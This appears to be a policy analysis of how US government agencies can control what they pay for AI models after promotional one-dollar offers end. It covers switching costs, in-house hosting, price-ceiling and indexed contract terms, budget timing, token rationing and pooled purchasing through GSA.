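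*SkillSmith* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much performance agencies might lose by avoiding Chinese models. With the same skills, Google's Gemma-4-31B completed 81.7% of simulated office tasks, and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B completed 89.0%. On harder tasks across several apps, Gemma completed 66.1% and Qwen 78.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemma because the skills were built for Qwen. USAi's only open-weight language model is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which dates from April 2025.

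Running a model in-house is expensive for a single agency. The estimate below assumes two servers, so that the model stays available if one fails, and uses the earlier specialist rate of $150 an hour. The equipment prices are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with eight AI chips each | $350,000 each, lasting four years | $175,000 |
| Power and data center space | $50,000 per server | $100,000 |
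| Two engineers | 1,800 hours each | $540,000 |
| Security approval | 2,000 hours, spread over four years | $75,000 |
| Total | | $890,000 |

That is more than four times the claims office's AI bill of $196,560, and more than five times what the agency of 10,000 would pay for short chats on Claude. If all 4,000 active users ran agents, the agency would pay $11.59 million, but they would use about 5.5 trillion tokens a year, probably far more than two servers can process.

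Most agencies would do better to pay a commercial host by the token for an open-weight model. Several hosts can offer the same model, so an agency can switch hosts without retesting its prompts from scratch. It should get security approval for a second host before it needs to switch.

### When readiness pays for itself

An agency can prepare too much as well as too little. Let k be what it spends each year on being able to switch, M the extra margin this stops a supplier from charging each year, p the yearly chance of a forced exit, and L the loss that preparation avoids if one happens. The spending pays when:

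k < M + p × L

In the earlier estimate, the agency of 10,000 with 50 agents would pay $3.18 million to switch. Suppose it prepares as follows.

| Yearly preparation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Updating tests: 50 agents, 20 staff hours each | $75,000 |
| Keeping prompts and connectors in standard formats: 50 agents, 5 specialist hours each | $37,500 |
| Moving five agents as practice: 100 specialist hours each | $75,000 |
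| Keeping a second supplier's approval current: 200 specialist hours | $30,000 |
| Running 5,000 test tasks at $1.26 each | $6,300 |
| Total (k) | $223,800 |

If this preparation halves the switching cost, it saves $1.59 million in a forced exit. If it also shortens the interruption by four weeks, it saves another $1.2 million, because AI saves each of the 4,000 users an hour a week, and an hour is worth $75. L is then $2.79 million. With a one-in-ten chance of a forced exit each year, p × L is $279,000, so the preparation pays for itself even if it doesn't affect the supplier's price. In that case, it breaks even at a chance of 8% a year, or about one forced exit every 12 years.

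If the chance is 2%, p × L is $55,800, and the preparation would have to hold down the price by $168,000 a year to be worthwhile. An agency that plans three years ahead might accept a markup of up to $1.06 million a year before leaving, and halving the switching cost would lower that limit by $530,000. A supplier negotiating a large private contract might charge a third of that $530,000, but one selling at published token prices could hardly do so.

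The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. Federal agencies had to drop Claude within seven months of the first $1 offers, but one such event is a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate. The rule also leaves out the benefit of having tests ready when a model is retired, which happens more regularly. Casey and colleagues report that Verint has to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months, and the same tests would help an agency each time it had to do so.

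An agency that uses AI only for chat has much less to gain from preparation. Its switching cost is $840,000, and its staff can open another service the same day, so their work would hardly be interrupted. Even if preparation halved that cost, it would save only $42,000 a year on average, assuming a one-in-ten chance of a forced exit each year. That would cover a second approved chat service and a small test set, but not a team to run the agency's own model.

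## Commitments on future prices

A price commitment is a binding promise about what the buyer will pay after the promotional period. It limits the price directly, while an agency's ability to switch suppliers limits it only through the threat of leaving. Jessica Tillipman urged agencies to get such commitments while the dollar offers were still running. The public terms of autumn 2026 commit suppliers to a percentage discount, which is one of the weaker forms of commitment because the supplier still sets the price being discounted.

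### What a supplier can promise

| Form | Promise | What the supplier can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed renewal price | A set price per user or per year, agreed before the trial | Usage limits, if the contract leaves them open |
| Percentage off list | A constant discount | The list price |
| Ceiling per token | A highest rate per million tokens | The number of tokens a job takes |
| Ceiling per task | A highest charge for each completed job | The quality of the work |
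| Best-price promise | No comparable customer pays less | The price for everyone |
| Cap on yearly increases | A rise of at most, say, 5% a year | The price of new products |
| Option years | Later years at stated prices, which the buyer may decline | Nothing that the contract states |

How much a cap on price increases protects an agency depends on the price it starts from. No supplier would agree to limit increases on a $1 price to 5% a year. If the cap starts from the list price, it doesn't limit the jump from $1 to that price.

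GSA's Schedule contracts have long included a kind of best-price promise. If a supplier cuts its price for an agreed group of customers, it must cut the government's price too, although suppliers that report their sales data to GSA are exempt. Such promises are hard to check, because large customers' contracts are private and often bundle several products. They can also discourage discounts. In 1990, Congress required drug makers to give their best private price to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and their largest discounts to other buyers then shrank.

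Option years suit federal agencies because only the buyer can use them. Before using one, a contracting officer must find that it is the best way to meet the need. A long-standing federal clause also lets an agency extend a service for up to six months at the contract's existing rates. If a one-dollar order had included that clause, the agency would have had a strong argument for six more months at that price, so a supplier might have refused to include the clause.

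### One agency in four cases

The test below uses the agency of 10,000 from the earlier examples, but counts only its 1,000 heavy users. They run 2.3 million agent tasks a year at 600,000 tokens each. At $3.50 per million tokens, less 40%, each task costs $1.26 and the annual bill is $2.90 million. Every commitment in the table starts with that bill.

In the second case, a new model from the same supplier does the same work for a thirteenth of the price, and the agency moves to it. In the third, the supplier retires the model the agency uses, and the cheapest replacement costs four times as much.

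| Commitment | List prices double | Equal capability costs a thirteenth | Cheap model retired | Ten times the tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% off list | $5.80 million | $0.22 million | $11.59 million | $28.98 million |
| $2.10 per million tokens at most, for one named model | $2.90 million | $0.22 million | $11.59 million | $28.98 million |
| The same ceiling, covering replacements | $2.90 million | $0.22 million | $2.90 million | $28.98 million |
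| Token rate rises by 5% at most, covering replacements | $3.04 million | $0.22 million | $3.04 million | $28.98 million |
| $1.26 per completed task at most | $2.90 million | $0.22 million | $2.90 million | $2.90 million |
| Fixed at $2,898 per heavy user | $2.90 million | $2.90 million | $2.90 million | $2.90 million |

A best-price promise would give the same bills as the 40% discount, unless some other customer had negotiated a ceiling.

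The percentage discount fails in three of the four cases. The fixed price fails only when the market falls, but the agency then pays 13 times what it needs to. Option years would let the agency decline the fixed price and take the cheaper model. If that model came from a rival, though, the move would cost about $3.18 million, by the earlier estimate for an agency with 50 agents. The agency would save $2.68 million a year, so it would take about 14 months to recover that cost.

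All four cases have some basis in what suppliers have done or what researchers have measured.

OpenAI doubled its price per token between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* gives the new rates as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, up from $2.50 and $15. OpenAI expected shorter replies to offset part of the increase. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, looked at users who switched their main model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and compared their costs a few days before and after the launch. Costs rose by 49% to 92%, depending on the length of the prompt, though the period was short and some users may have given the new model harder work. A full doubling would exactly cancel the 50% discount that OpenAI later gave agencies. A price ceiling that named only GPT-5.4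 would not have prevented the increase, because GPT-5.5 was a new product.

Claude Haiku 3, one of Anthropic's small models, cost $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.25 per million written in Anthropic's 2025 price list. Anthropic retired it on 20 April 2026 and recommended Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's *Model deprecations*), which cost four times as much. In October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, according to Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)*. An office with short prompts that moved to Haiku 4.5 paid four times the old price for about half a year, and could then switch to Haiku 5.5 for less than half the old price. Customers who already used Haiku 3 through Google's cloud could keep it until 23 August (Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*), which would have shortened the period at the higher price to about six weeks.

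A price ceiling for a named model is also likely to expire early. None of the Claude models that Anthropic now lists is guaranteed to be available after 9 November 2027, more than a year before the company's 40% discount for agencies ends. An agency could therefore keep the discount for its full term but lose every model it was using when it signed.

A tenfold rise in token use is plausible if an office moves work from chatbots to agents. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as basic chatbot queries.

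The thirteenfold fall is the least certain number, since estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. Even at 3.23-fold, the agency with a fixed price would overpay by $2.0 million in the year. Over 27 months, the length of OpenAI's agreement, the same capability would become about 14 times cheaper at that slower rate.

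### Gaps in a price per token

The amount of text in a token varies by model. Claude models from version 4.7 on divide the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, which attributes the figure to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists a 10% surcharge on the token price of its newer models if the customer requires processing in the United States.

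Suppose the agency moves from an older Sonnet model at $3 and $15 to Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. The price per token falls by a third, but with 30% more tokens and the 10% surcharge, the agency's bill falls by only about 5%, from $2.90 million to $2.76 million. A supplier could raise the bill without breaking a ceiling on the price per token if its new model counted more tokens for the same text. The contract can prevent this by fixing the method of counting, or by setting the ceiling per thousand words.

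Some charges are separate from the token price. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 per hour of running time for agents that it hosts. If each of the agency's tasks needed five searches and ten minutes, these charges would add about $146,000 a year. OpenAI's offer to government halves the price of "eligible first-party usage", so an agency should check which charges are eligible before relying on the discount.

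GSA called the OpenAI agreement "more than two years of stable, discounted pricing", but only the percentage is stable.

A price ceiling per task closes most of these gaps but is the hardest to write. The contract has to define a completed task, for example a claim file in which the agent has found every missing document, and someone has to check a sample. Otherwise the supplier can save money by letting the agent stop early. A per-task ceiling works best for repetitive jobs whose results staff can verify. For a general-purpose chat tool, an agency would do better with a token ceiling and a budget.

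### What a guarantee costs the supplier

Suppliers have reason to avoid long guarantees, because they commit to most of their costs before they know how much service they will sell. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Even spread over ten years, the upfront cost would be more than four times the running cost. A supplier that guarantees its price until 2029 also doesn't know what it will pay for chips in 2028. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

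The guarantees are also one-sided. A buyer with a price ceiling and no minimum purchase pays less when market prices fall, but never more than the ceiling when they rise. A company can offer the supplier something in return, such as a minimum spend over three years. A federal agency usually can't, because it can't commit money that Congress has not yet provided, except under special multiyear contracts.

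This objection is more serious for some kinds of ceiling than for others. At Anthropic's average margin, serving costs about 15% of list price, or $0.53 of the $3.50 in the example. A ceiling of $2.10 per million tokens would stay above the cost of serving until that cost had quadrupled. The supplier also has to pay for research and new data centers out of the difference, so the ceiling would strain its finances before then, but a token ceiling at today's price looks like a modest risk in a market where costs have been falling.

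With a price ceiling per task, the supplier also bears the risk that tasks need more tokens than expected. If each task took ten times as many tokens, it would cost about $3.15 to serve and bring in $1.26, so the supplier would lose $4.3 million a year on 2.3 million tasks. The supplier could reasonably refuse a ceiling if the agency designs the agents, since careless instructions could cause the increase. A supplier that builds and runs the agents itself has more control over the token count and less reason to refuse. The two sides could also agree on an allowance, such as one million tokens per task, and share the cost of any tokens above it.

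An indexed price shares the risk of changing costs more generally. The contract links the price to a published figure that neither side controls:

new price = old price × (1 + buyer's share × change in the index)

The index might track the hourly rent of a standard AI chip. Suppose the buyer bears half of any change in the index. If chip rents rise by 40%, the token price rises by 20%, from $2.10 to $2.52, and the agency's bill goes from $2.90 million to $3.48 million. If rents fall by 60%, the price falls by 30%, to $1.47, and the bill to $2.03 million. The contract can also set a highest and lowest price, so the agency knows its maximum rate when it plans its budget. Federal rules already allow fixed-price contracts that adjust with a published index. No AI agreement with a public agency seems to have used such an adjustment yet, at least publicly.

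Chip rents are an imperfect guide to what AI should cost, because much of the fall in the price of a given capability comes from better models and software that need less computing for the same job. An agency whose price is tied to a chip index could see it fall by 30% while newer models did the same work for a tenth of the cost. It would still need the right to use new models at their own, lower prices. With that right and a token ceiling that covers replacements, the agency would have most of the protection in the table, and the index would mainly be useful for getting the supplier to sign a longer contract.

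### Budgets written before the price is known

Even a fair price can cause budget problems if an agency learns it too late. Federal agencies normally send their budget requests to the White House about a year before the budget year begins. They were therefore preparing requests for the year starting in October 2026 when the dollar offers appeared, but OpenAI and GSA did not announce the new price until September 2026.

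If Congress has not passed a budget in time, agencies usually continue at about the previous year's level of funding. If an agency paid a dollar for its AI service that year and the price has since risen, it has to take the difference from another activity.

Most operating money also expires at the end of the fiscal year, so an agency can lose by budgeting too much or too little. Suppose it sets aside $2.90 million for tokens. If staff use 30% less than expected, $870,000 goes unspent and the agency may lose it. If they use 30% more, the money runs out in early July, 12 weeks before the fiscal year ends. Under the Antideficiency Act, the agency can't pay the excess and explain later, as a company might.

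OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) promises agencies usage estimates and spend controls. A spend control can be an alert, which warns someone while the service continues, or a hard limit, which stops the service. An alert at 80% of the annual budget gives 73 days' notice if use is steady, but only a week if tokens per task have risen tenfold. At that rate, a budget for a year starting on October 1 would run out in early November. An alert on daily spending would catch the increase within days.

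### Who is cut off

The US Army's chief information officer announced unlimited AI tokens in May 2026. By mid-June the shared pool had run out and limits were back, according to an email to staff of the Combat Capabilities Development Command, a research and engineering organization. Wired reported the email, which Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* quotes, and added that nobody knew whether the pool would be renewed after 1 October.

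John Mark Suhy, technology chief at the contractor Greystones Group, complains in the opinion piece *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* (Suhy, 2026) that the limits applied equally to everyone, so an engineer working on a weapons decision lost as much as someone tidying up slides. People who had not used their tokens had reportedly received emails encouraging them to use more.

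Suhy gives the individual allowance as at least 200,000 tokens a month and the Army's annual supply as 100 million. At 200,000 a month each, 100 million tokens would supply only about 42 people for a year, so that figure is probably for one purchase and not the whole Army. The individual allowance is small enough to explain the trouble, since it covers about 33 of the short chats in the earlier example, or a third of one agent task.

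An equal usage limit is easy to administer, but some of the heaviest users may be doing the most valuable work. If units can buy more with their own money, access depends on which units have money left. The U.S. Army planned for such purchases from the start. *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* said that the central office had bought a limited supply and that organizations could buy their own tokens after a 30-day trial.

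Suhy proposes limits by type of task and a reserve that can't be used for routine work. For the agency in the example, a 10% reserve would be $290,000, enough for about five weeks of normal use. The benefits office could keep the reserve for flagging claimants who have no money for food, and stop research summaries first. He also suggests sending easy requests to cheaper models, which may save more than any limit. To do this, an agency has to record usage by task as well as by person, so that it knows what each task costs.

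Private companies face the same problem. 404 Media obtained internal messages from half a dozen companies, including Adobe and Amazon, that were limiting employees' use of AI or withdrawing expensive models. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. But a company can increase its budget within a month, while an agency may have to ask Congress for more money.

### Who can get a commitment

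A single agency has little bargaining power. The $2.90 million in the example is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If all 3.5 million federal employees with access used AI as intensively as this agency's staff, with one heavy user in every ten, their use would cost about $1 billion a year, or roughly 1.5% of that revenue. Spending on that scale would give GSA some bargaining power, but not enough to dictate terms.

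Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said in a webinar covered by FedScoop that resellers each negotiated independently with agencies before OneGov. Pooled buying saves each agency the work of negotiating and makes it harder for a supplier to single out a department that has come to depend on it.

So far, GSA has obtained discounts and longer terms. Its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said the agency wanted to turn its short OneGov deals into "longer term, scalable programs", MeriTalk reported. A longer promotion, like the 18 months from xAI and Perplexity, delays the price increase without limiting it, and gives staff six more months to build agents. GSA had its best chance to ask for a cap on second-year prices in August 2025, when at least five suppliers were willing to accept almost any price to get into government.

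Small local bodies gain most from pooling, because they could not negotiate on their own. A town with 50 employees who write short chats would pay about $1,700 a year at OpenAI's half price. Negotiating a price ceiling would cost the town more in legal fees than a doubling of the price would. Such a town needs a standard contract that already includes the ceiling. A large department with hundreds of agents may have enough at stake to negotiate its own ceiling per task, on top of the common terms.

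The main objection to pooled buying is that it also concentrates dependence. If GSA accepts a weak clause, every agency is stuck with it. Because the OpenAI and Anthropic discounts end within about a month of each other, thousands of federal, state and local bodies could have to renew at almost the same time, and both suppliers will know it. A joint refusal to pay would hurt a supplier far more than one agency's refusal, but the threat is less credible because the government would have to move hundreds of thousands of users at once.

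The objection is stronger against having agencies share end dates and suppliers than against having them share prices. GSA could negotiate one ceiling with each of several suppliers and let agencies choose among them, as it largely does now. It could also stagger the end dates so that a third of agencies renewed each year. If a supplier then raised its price for the first third, the other agencies would have a year or two to start moving their agents elsewhere, and the supplier would have to weigh the extra revenue against losing those agencies.
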